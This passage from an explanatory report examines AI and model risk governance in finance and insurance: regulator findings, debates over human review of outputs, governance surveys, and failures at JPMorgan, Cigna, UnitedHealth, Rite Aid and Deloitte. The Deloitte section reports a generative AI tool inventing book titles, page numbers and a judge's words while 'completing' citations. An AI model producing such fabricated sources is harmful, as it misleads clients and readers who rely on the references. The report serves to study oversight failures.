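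The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, compared firms' records and found that some firms' model inventories contradicted their own policies, according to slides from the Bank's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025). For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while the inventory listed some as low. An auditor who read only the policy would miss this, and the models could receive less scrutiny than the firm had promised.

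The PRA also considered the monitoring to be too infrequent. Six months between checks may be too long for a model that adjusts itself as new data arrive, because many small changes can together make it very different from the version that validators approved.

The slides also warn about the reasons shown to reviewers. Many firms use standard methods to estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a model's output. These methods assume that the pieces are unrelated, which is rarely true. For example, income and rent tend to rise together, so a method may attribute to rent an effect that comes mostly from income. A loan officer who sees "main factor: rent" might then check the wrong document or give the applicant a wrong explanation. The Bank of England concludes that such methods are likely to mislead people about how a model behaves. Validators should test the displayed reasons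 as well as the scores.

### The dispute over human review of each output

Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a human in the loop, but ASIC found that this meant different things. At some firms, a person made the decision and used the model's output as one consideration. Others sent only exceptions to a person, involved people in training the model, or had someone test it from time to time. Where people were involved only in training or occasional testing, a wrong recommendation could reach a customer without anyone having seen it.

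By 2026, some regulators were warning that overseeing individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would for work done without AI. The article attributes this view to executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), though another version names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB. The FSB's sound practices still include human approval for some actions by AI agents.

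Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent that trades or makes payments "is unlikely to be realistic" and that better accountability frameworks may be needed. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

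Breeden's objection is about whether human review is feasible, while the one in Risk.net is about whether it works. A bank might have excellent reviewers who cannot keep up with an agent that makes thousands of trades. An insurer might have enough staff to read every letter that a language model drafts, but they could still miss an error that looks plausible.

Financial firms have raised similar doubts. The Bank of England reported that participants at the roundtables in late 2025 questioned the idea of a human in the loop for AI agents, and that several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. The firms know the practical difficulties well, but they also benefit from rules that let them deploy AI with fewer staff.

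APRA, by contrast, lists "human involvement for high-risk decisions and accountability" among its minimum expectations. The chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority took a position between the two, calling for clear accountability and "the right human oversight" in a speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a check can be necessary even if it is inadequate by itself. APRA expects clear ownership and continuous monitoring, which are much of what being responsible for the whole process would involve. It does not ask for a person to approve every output.

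If a reviewer at the home insurer confirmed every suggestion, but nobody monitored the model or was accountable for the process as a whole, neither APRA nor the officials quoted by Risk.net would be satisfied. Both should accept an arrangement in which the head of claims is accountable for the whole process, the risk team monitors it, straightforward approvals go out automatically, and a reviewer decides every proposed rejection.

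In the difficult version, the insurer has the same monitoring and accountable manager but also sends rejections automatically. If rejecting a claim counts as a high-risk decision, the insurer would probably fall short of APRA's expectation. The officials said that output checks are not enough, which leaves open whether a firm may drop them.

A conflict could arise where decisions are both high-risk and too fast for a person to review first. Suppose a bank's agent screens 50,000 payments an hour and blocks 0.2% of them as suspected fraud. Waiting for a person to approve each block would hold up the payment anyway. But checking 100 blocked payments an hour, at five minutes each, would occupy eight or nine reviewers, so the bank could have people check every block soon afterwards and release the legitimate payments. It could not have people check the other 49,900 payments, some of which may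 be fraudulent.

APRA's letter does not define "human involvement" or "high-risk". If involvement includes setting the agent's limits and reviewing blocked payments afterwards, the bank can meet the expectation and Breeden's objection does not apply. If it means approval in advance, the bank would have to slow the agent down or keep it out of high-risk decisions. The broader reading is more workable but easier to abuse, since almost any firm can say that a person set the limits.

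The experiments support the officials' doubts about checking outputs, because participants often missed errors even when they had the right answer in front of them. There is much less evidence that responsibility for the whole process works better. That responsibility could exist only on an organisational chart, and at the credit model's firm, a senior committee learned of serious faults and left the model running for months.

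The person responsible for the process therefore needs the authority to stop it. APRA and ASIC's *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026), which mainly concerns cyberattacks, reports that firms saw a need to decide how to escalate an incident and who has authority before one occurs, because there may be little time to do so during it. At the home insurer, the board could let the head of claims and the head of risk each suspend the model without the other's consent. It could also run a practice shutdown to find out whether the reviewers can handle the claims without the model.

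## What surveys show about roles, ownership and undisclosed use

Surveys cover far more companies than regulators can inspect. But survey researchers rarely ask for documents, so a respondent can report a committee that never meets or an inventory that is incomplete. One Australian firm believed its inventory was complete until ASIC asked for a list. Published figures for the share of companies with AI governance range from 24% to 83%, depending on the question and who answered it.

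### How many companies have an owner or a risk review

Named owners seem to be common in finance. In the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 84% of firms had a person accountable for AI, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* gives the sample as 118 firms, so the margin of error would be about seven percentage points if the Bank had picked them at random.

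Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, describes the latest edition of the survey as voluntary, and firms that volunteer may have better governance than those that don't. Suppose half of all firms have an accountable person, and 40% of those firms respond, compared with 20% of the others. Then 67% of respondents would have one.

The Bank of England published that edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had reached 86%, up from 75% in 2024. The 84% figure for accountable people therefore predates the newest adopters. It also doesn't count model owners, so a bank with one accountable executive and 100 models could answer yes without naming an owner for any model.

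Employees are less sure that anyone is accountable. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked people whose organisations use AI whether someone there was accountable for overseeing it. In advanced economies 55% agreed at least somewhat, compared with 72% in emerging economies. Some of the others may have an accountable person at work without knowing it. But a claims reviewer who doubts a recommendation can't raise it with someone they don't know about, so employees' answers are a better guide than executives' to whether the arrangement works.

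Formal risk reviews appear to be less common than named owners. In *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), the British standards body BSI reports on its 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders. Only 30% said their organisation had a process for assessing AI risks, and 35% said it formally assessed how well its AI systems performed. BSI also cites AI Company Data Initiative data on 3,000 companies, of which 28% conducted AI impact assessments and 12% had policies on human oversight.

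### Why surveys disagree about "AI governance"

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). It found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, while BSI found that 24% had an AI governance programme. The table lists these figures with others, including one from Cisco (2026), a maker of networking and security products.

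| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP | More than 670 people, 2024 | "Currently working on AI governance" | 77% |
| IAPP | The same people | A committee for AI, or one that discusses AI among other topics | 39% |
| BSI | More than 850 business leaders, 2025 | Formal processes that control AI use | 47% |
| BSI | The same people | An AI governance programme | 24% |
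| Foundry, cited by BSI | 662 IT leaders and 249 business users, 2026 | A steering committee or task force, or the intention to set one up | 83% |
| Cisco | More than 5,200 IT and security staff with privacy duties, 2026 | A dedicated AI governance committee | Up to 77% (23% lacked one) |

IAPP's survey asked whether organisations were "working on" AI governance, which could mean only that one lawyer had started to draft a policy. The question was so broad that 30% of organisations not yet using AI answered yes. A yes therefore doesn't show that an organisation has a governance programme, which suggests staff and procedures already in place.

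The wording of a question can change the result considerably, even within one survey, where the respondents and date are the same. In IAPP's survey, 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance, while 39% of all organisations and 49% of those working on it had a committee. In BSI's survey, the figure was 47% for formal processes and 24% for a programme. Differences of this size could account for most of the gap between IAPP's 77% and BSI's 24%, though IAPP probably also reached more people who work on governance.

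Cisco referred to a dedicated committee, a stricter test than IAPP's, yet its figure is almost twice as high. Wording therefore can't explain the gap, and later fieldwork and a different mix of companies are more likely reasons. Only 12% of Cisco's respondents described their committee as mature and proactive, so many committees may be new. Foundry's 83% is hardly comparable with either figure because it includes companies that only intend to set up a committee.

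Even with the same question, survey results also depend on the size and age of the companies sampled. According to BSI, 34% of large enterprises have an AI governance programme, compared with 16% of small and medium-sized ones. The figure is 28% for organisations more than ten years old and 11% for those under five.

### Who holds the responsibility

No single department dominates AI governance. In IAPP's survey, 22% of respondents said privacy had primary responsibility for it, 22% said legal and compliance, 17% said IT and 10% said data governance. The most senior person in AI governance reported to the head of legal in 23% of organisations and to the chief risk officer in 4%. Risk and audit staff were more often involved than in charge. 40% of respondents said risk management had taken on or would take on additional responsibility, and 25% said the same of internal audit.

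These results probably overstate the role of privacy teams. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". The article's figure of 67% for companies where privacy teams have primary responsibility for AI governance appears to be a misreading. In IAPP's summary of the 2025 report, 67% is the share of respondents at organisations where privacy teams lead AI governance who felt confident of complying with the EU AI Act.

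IAPP uses that confidence to judge who should lead, and concludes that privacy and ethics teams are good candidates and that IT and internal audit are poor ones. Confidence was 74% where ethics and compliance led and 36% where IT did, and 38% of respondents in the audit group were not at all confident. But confidence doesn't measure compliance, and auditors may be less confident because they have looked for problems. Company size could also explain part of the pattern, as organisations where ethics and compliance led averaged 43,460 employees, against 24,565 for the whole sample. Internal audit's need to stay independent is a better reason for it not to lead.

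IT appears much more powerful when the question is who decides whether to buy and adopt AI. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that 42% of organisations leave these decisions to the chief information officer or head of IT. Schellman sells AI assessments, and its article gives no sample size. The article adds that in most of these organisations the same executive is accountable if the tool fails, and no other function can challenge the decision. That gives the executive a reason to rate the tool's risk as low. A survey that asked only whether AI had an owner would count this arrangement as a success.

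Most UK finance firms in the 2024 survey named three or more accountable people or bodies, and 72% included executive leadership, according to Financial Reporter. BSI found little evidence that any one way of assigning responsibility prevents failures better than the others.

### What the sponsors sell

Many of these surveys come from organisations that sell help with AI governance. BSI's report recommends BSI's training courses and self-assessment tools. IAPP offers training and certification, and produced its report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. These organisations have a reason to choose questions and headlines that make companies look unprepared, though that doesn't make their figures false.

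In 2026, the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton asked nearly 1,000 business leaders to name up to three organisational causes of AI underperformance or failure. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports that 46% named governance or compliance barriers, ahead of insufficient training at 31% and poor data readiness at 23%. A "barrier" could mean too little governance, or it could equally mean too much, such as a slow approval committee or a privacy rule that blocked a project. The figure is also a share of respondents, so it doesn't mean that governance caused 46% of failures.

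Grant Thornton also asked about passing an outside audit of AI governance within 90 days, and 78% were not strongly confident that they could, including those who were fairly confident. The choice of threshold can change the result a lot. IAPP reported that 52% were confident in complying with the EU AI Act, but it counted people who were "somewhat" confident as well as those who were "totally" confident.

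A partner at Grant Thornton says that leaders who invest in governance move faster. In the survey, 58% of companies that had fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. Pilots seldom earn much revenue, however well a company governs them, so the comparison is weak evidence that governance helps.

Survey results also depend on which answers are offered. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), from a company that sells compliance software, surveyed 230 US banking professionals. Asked about the greatest challenge to expanding AI safely, 36% chose model governance and validation, more than chose any other answer. But when asked which controls most urgently needed strengthening, more chose fairness controls (29%) and continuous monitoring (27%) than model governance and validation. Monitoring was not a separate option in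 the first question, so some people who care about it may have chosen model governance there. A reader who saw only the first result could conclude that banks most urgently need more validators.

### Whether an owner has ever stopped a model

A survey that asks only whether an AI model has a named owner doesn't measure what that owner does or has the authority to do. Two insurers could both answer yes about their claims models. At one, the owner might have suspended the model twice last year after reviewers reported strange rejections. At the other, the owner might never have seen an error report and might need the chief executive's permission to switch the model off. Listing AI agents on the organisational chart, which 23% of managers in one survey said their company did, is even weaker evidence of oversight.

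Survey responses suggest that many companies would struggle to stop an AI system. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), based on more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as IT audit and cybersecurity, reports a lack of confidence that organisations could halt AI systems quickly in a security incident, and uncertainty about who would be accountable for harm. These are opinions, and respondents who have never tried to stop a system may be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

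Surveyors could learn more by asking about events, such as how many models the company suspended, restricted or rejected in the past year, who raised each problem, and how long the model kept running afterwards. They could also ask how many models the company had in use. A company with 80 models and no suspensions might have excellent models, or owners who never act. To tell which, surveyors would also need to know how many serious problems staff reported. Ten reports and no action would be a bad sign, but a lack of reports might mean that nobody was looking for problems.

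Perhaps few companies can answer. In IAPP's survey, 61% of respondents said a lack of tangible metrics made it difficult to report on AI governance. Managers might also be reluctant to admit a suspension.

### AI use that employees conceal

An owner can't review AI use that nobody has disclosed. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 57% of employees admitted to using AI in non-transparent ways, such as presenting its output as their own or not revealing that they had used it. The study surveyed over 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). KPMG, which advises companies on AI, helped fund the study, but University of Melbourne researchers conducted it independently.

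The 57% includes people who did this only rarely, so someone who once let a chatbot tidy an email without mentioning it counts the same as someone who submits AI-written risk assessments every week. The figure also appears to cover only employees who use AI. If so, the share of all employees is about 42%, because 27% never use AI at work. Some people may also have hidden their behaviour from the researchers, even though the survey was anonymous, which would make the figure too low.

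Much of this use is probably missing from the model inventory. Among employees who use AI at work, 70% use free public tools, 42% use tools their employer provides, and some use both. About half have put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public tool, and 56% have used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to.

Policies don't seem to prevent misuse. Uploading sensitive material and similar breaches were most common where employees said their organisation had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy to guide its use (56%), and least common where it had no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. But they counted breaking the organisation's AI rules as a breach, and employees are less able to do that where there are no rules. Companies may also have introduced bans because staff were already misusing AI.

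Training also has a mixed record. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report inappropriate or careless use (63% against 46%), even after the researchers accounted for how often employees used AI. Trained staff may be better at recognising their own misuse, or feel entitled to make their own rules. They were also more likely to check AI's work critically most of the time (53% against 40%).

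Employees hiding their use of AI is a different problem from a company failing to label its own models. If the home insurer's screen says only "Recommended action", the reviewer who follows it isn't hiding anything. Surveys can't easily measure how often companies leave models unlabeled, because people can't report a model they don't know about. The closest question in the study was whether people are informed when AI makes or informs decisions about them, and 50% of employees in advanced economies agreed that they are. The insurer could measure this better by showing staff ten of the screens they use, asking which contain a model's output, and comparing their answers with the inventory.

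The insurer could estimate concealed use with randomised response, a survey method that makes honest answers safer. Each employee privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether an individual's "yes" is an admission. If 280 of 400 employees say yes, about 200 of those answers come from the coin. The other 80 come from the 200 or so people who answered truthfully, so about 40% of staff have concealed AI use. The coin makes the estimate less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 49%, compared with 35% to 45% if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The method also gives only a total, so the insurer would still need purchase records, network logs and conversations with teams to find out which recommendations the hidden tools had influenced.

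## Failures reconstructed by inquiries, courts and reporters

Outsiders seldom learn how a company's staff handled a model's output until something goes wrong. Investigators may then obtain emails, reporters may obtain internal files, and the company may have to explain in public what its reviewers did. People have reconstructed failures this way at a bank, two health insurers, a pharmacy chain and a consultancy. The bank and the consultancy admitted serious faults in their reviews. The other three dispute much of what their accusers say, and no court has ruled on the main allegations.

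### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested spare deposits, and the press named the affair the "London Whale" after one of them. The case involved a statistical model run on spreadsheets rather than AI, but it is relevant because a separate group at the bank, outside the trading office, had to approve models before use.

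The model estimated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on most days. A portfolio with a 95% one-day VaR of $66 million should lose more than that on about one day in 20. In January 2012 CIO's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. Staff told senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, about the breach and said an improved model would soon be ready. When CIO switched to the new model at the end of the month, its VaR halved from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The switch ended the breach and left the traders room to take more risk.

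The executives therefore knew that a new model was coming, but they knew much less about how the bank had built it. In a January 2013 report on the losses, a task force of JPMorgan managers said that the developer had never built a VaR model before and had not received the support he asked for. Staff ran the model by manually copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets.

One spreadsheet also contained a formula error. To measure how far a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

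Intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

Actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the intended formula would give 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The spreadsheet halved every movement, so the portfolio looked less volatile than it was. The task force concluded that the error probably lowered the VaR but could not say by how much, partly because it did not know whether the error affected every type of contract. The traders had wanted a new model because they thought the old one overstated their risk, so the wrong formula may explain only part of the fall in VaR.

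The bank's Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January. The reviewers knew about the manual spreadsheets and expected CIO to automate them, but it never did. They asked for only limited back-testing (comparing the model's predictions with past results) and did not analyse the results closely enough. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried under pressure from CIO, which may have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws. Nine months earlier, US supervisors had called for effective challenge of models in their SR 11-7 guidance. The group was formally independent of the traders but apparently lacked the standing to make them wait.

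A conditional approval is of little use if nobody enforces the conditions. The bank could have made its approval of the model expire unless CIO automated the spreadsheets by a set date.

CIO's other risk limits should have been a second check. Staff routinely reported breaches to traders, managers and risk personnel, but the bank largely ignored the breaches or raised the limits, according to a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). By 17 April, CIO had been over one limit for 71 days, by 1,074%, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The notices reached the right people but did not oblige any of them to reduce the risk.

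JPMorgan Chase stopped using the value-at-risk model in May 2012. *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides the bank published that July, described the "judgment, execution and escalation" of its Chief Investment Office (CIO) as poor. According to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*, the task force concluded in its final report that operational errors in the model had masked the losses.

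Critics questioned whether managers could investigate their own bank. In *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, Gandel (2013) points out that the task force described its views on Dimon as consistent with Dimon's own conclusions. Wall Street on Parade's *JPMorgan Puts Jamie Dimon Underlings In Charge of Investigating Dimon’s Failures* quotes the task force acknowledging that regulators might see the facts differently.

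The Senate investigators, who spent nine months on the case and reviewed nearly 90,000 documents (Compliance Week), were harsher. The subcommittee's chairman accused the trading operation of hiding losses and dodging oversight, and the report criticised the OCC for failing to investigate the trades properly (Los Angeles Times, 2013). Naked Capitalism goes further and treats the new model as part of a cover-up.

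The remedy depends on whether the bank was careless or wanted a lower risk figure. More thorough reviewers could have found the formula error. But if the traders wanted the new model because it would lower their reported risk, someone also needed to ask why they were rushing to replace the old one while over their limit.

In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required it to make changes. The bank told investors that many of the changes matched its own task force's recommendations and that it had begun to carry them out. Later that year it agreed to pay US and British regulators about $920 million.

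### Cigna's batches of denials

At Cigna, a large US health insurer, the dispute is about how individual outputs are reviewed. Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes an algorithm that flags combinations Cigna does not consider acceptable. Company doctors then sign off on the denials in batches. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors signed off without seeing any patient records.

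Cigna's doctors knew that software had picked out the claims, so a label on the screen would not have given them new information. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told Rucker and colleagues that they expect these doctors to examine patient records, review coverage policies and use their expertise. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

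At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months took 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Encouraging the existing doctors to be more careful could not have closed that gap. Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors or send them far fewer claims.

Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, fairly inexpensive procedures. It also objected that ProPublica's story described the denials as refusals of care, although patients had already received the treatment. ProPublica replied that the story did not describe them that way and had quoted Cigna on this point.

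Cigna's defence has some merit. If 50 claims fail the same rule for the same reason, a doctor who has already checked the rule may learn little from reading the 50 files, unless some patients had a medical reason that the diagnosis code leaves out. But then it matters more to review the rule, which needs a named owner and regular tests against full patient records. The doctor's click adds almost nothing to that review, and it gives patients and regulators the impression that someone has considered each case.

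Patients' appeals would not reliably reveal a faulty rule either. Rogin reports for the broadcaster PBS that US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, a rule that wrongly rejected 1,000 claims would lead to about two appeals.

After ProPublica's story, Cigna said it welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed.

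### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, faces a lawsuit over whether a model advised its doctors or replaced them. The model, naviHealth's nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the US government pays for, mainly for older people.

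The plaintiffs, who include the estates of deceased patients, sued in November 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. They also allege that the company disciplined employees who strayed from the model's predictions. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff, families and care providers plan a patient's care. It says doctors make those decisions under the government's coverage rules and the terms of the plan.

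Both sides could cite a doctor's signature on a denial as evidence. To decide between their accounts, an investigator would need to know what the doctor read, how often doctors departed from the prediction, and what happened to employees who did.

An insurer can make nH Predict's estimates come true by acting on them, so a match between estimated and actual stays would not show that the estimates were right. Suppose the model estimates that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. Many families can't afford to pay for more, so the patient goes home and the estimate appears correct.

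The Senate subcommittee that had investigated JPMorgan examined UnitedHealth and two other insurers in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). It found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase followed UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, but the figures don't show how much of it was due to the model, because the company could also have changed its staff, its procedures or the types of request it reviewed. UnitedHealth responded that the report mischaracterised Medicare Advantage and its clinical practices.

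Law360 reports that in February 2025 a judge let part of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth proceed. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* says the surviving claims concern the company's plan documents, which state that clinical staff and physicians will make coverage decisions. A company that promises customers a human decision may therefore have to prove in court that a human made it. Its legal and product teams need to know how reviewers use the model before they write such a promise.

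UnitedHealth asked the court to first consider whether its nH Predict tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, and to allow wider requests for evidence only if the plaintiffs got past that stage. The judge refused in September 2025. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The court granted only part of the plaintiffs' request for documents, which UnitedHealth had opposed.

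In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for deciding whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about insurance premiums (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). No court had yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment.

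### Rite Aid's facial recognition alerts

Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system compared customers' faces with photographs on a watchlist and alerted store employees when it found a match. The employee who received this AI recommendation had to decide on the spot whether to follow the customer, ask them to leave or call the police.

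The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Rite Aid in December 2023. The company's employees knew that a system had produced the alerts, but the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not trained them adequately or warned them that the technology could produce false matches. The Record reports that employees were also ordered not to discuss the technology, which would have made it harder for a wrongly accused customer to learn what had happened.

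A hypothetical example shows why such a warning matters. Suppose 1,000 people enter a store in a day and two of them are on the watchlist. If the system recognises 90% of the people on the list and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else, it will produce about two correct alerts and ten false ones. An employee who doesn't know that only about one alert in six or seven is right may treat an alert as proof, but a warning would probably prompt a second look at the photograph.

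Employees could have prevented at least one of the incidents in the FTC's case against Rite Aid by checking the match before acting on it. The facial recognition system matched a Black woman with a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the alert was wrong, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. In another incident, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. CBS News reports that the FTC also said women and Black, Asian and Latino customers faced a higher risk of false matches.

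Other errors were hard for a single store to notice but would have been easy to find by sorting all the company's alerts by photograph. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx, in New York, added a photograph to the watchlist. Over the next several months it set off more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the company's total for that period, and 99% of them came from the Los Angeles area, according to the FTC. Four alerts placed the same person in both New York and California within 24 hours. Another person's photograph set off more than 900 alerts in more than 130 stores in five days. Each store averaged about seven alerts, or fewer than two a day, so its manager might not have suspected a problem.

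Rite Aid later switched to technology that let employees report a "bad match" and required them to do so, but the FTC alleged that the company did not make sure they did. Employees still recorded thousands of false matches, according to an FTC statement quoted in EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns against such surveillance, also says that the company did no validation studies. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had no working procedure for tracking how often alerts were false. The employees' reports were the evidence a validator would have needed, but the company did not use them to correct the system.

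Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations. It said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores, and that it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. But it agreed to a settlement that barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Because the company settled, no judge decided between the FTC's account and Rite Aid's. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025.

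### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte charged about A$440,000. Its final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist and credited a judge with words the judge never wrote.

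Deloitte used generative AI for two purposes, but the client had agreed to only one of them. Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance that it had proposed AI tools for analysing the framework's computer code and had set out the risks. The employment department consented after an internal assessment. At the end of the project, the team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations.

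The team may not have thought of these last tasks as a use of AI that a client would care about. But a language model asked to "complete" a citation may invent a missing title or page number. The false references came from this smaller use of AI, not the larger one whose risks the project team had analysed.

Deloitte had a policy on telling clients about AI use, and the firm said everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against source materials. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

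The client's staff also looked at the footnotes before publication. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems on 1 July, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The official had no reason to suspect that some of the sources were invented, because nobody had told the department that AI was used on the citations. If it had known, the department could have asked someone to look up each source.

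It later did so. A spreadsheet among the released documents marks each reference as accurate or in need of review, and several entries read "unable to find". At three minutes each, a first check of the report's more than 140 footnotes would have taken about seven hours.

The department published the report on 14 August, according to its statement in Region. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who works on welfare law, alerted the media to the errors, Fortune (2025) reports. A journalist contacted the department and Deloitte on 22 August. Deloitte's explanation then changed over less than two months:

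| Date in 2025 | What Deloitte said |
|---|---|
| 22 August | A few titles did not fully match their sources; the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list |
| 2 September | Generative AI tools had produced wrong citations, and its review had not caught all of them |
| 26 September | The summary of the court case had also contained errors |
| 14 October | It had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" |

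Deloitte wrote on 2 September that it had told the employment department about the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, disputed this in correspondence that the department released (*Urgent response requested*, Rishniw, 2025). She wrote that Deloitte had apologised promptly but had "at no point" attributed the errors to generative AI. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI. The final admission came in a letter of apology signed by Deloitte's chief executive in Australia (Deloitte, 2025).

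The corrected report of 26 September was the first version to disclose any use of AI. According to Malay Mail (2025), its appendix mentioned a department-licensed tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. This was the tool for analysing code. Deloitte's letter listing the changes does not mention any disclosure of the AI that had worked on the citations, which was the use that had gone wrong. If the list is complete, readers learned only about the use that the department had approved.

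The first corrections also raise doubts about how the team had used its sources. The original report cited one non-existent book six times, each time with its own page numbers. In August, Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same real book chapter and gave no page numbers. A source chosen afterwards may support a sentence, but it can't be the evidence the sentence was originally based on.

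Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. The invented references make it harder for a reader to decide which parts to trust without repeating the work, though they do not prove that Deloitte's analysis of the code was wrong. Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed a full review before the September correction, yet another corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

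Deloitte repaid about A$98,000, or 22% of its fee, and the partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The Department of Finance asked other agencies whether they had concerns about Deloitte's work. It was also reviewing the firm's place on the department's approved supplier list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

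The Department of Finance has since added AI clauses to some of its contract templates, though it did not say that Deloitte's report was the reason. Under these clauses, agencies state whether they consent to the supplier using AI. If they consent, the supplier may use only approved systems, and must check the output and keep detailed records. These terms would have covered the citations as well as the code, provided the team recognised both as uses of AI.

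### How selection and hindsight distort the evidence

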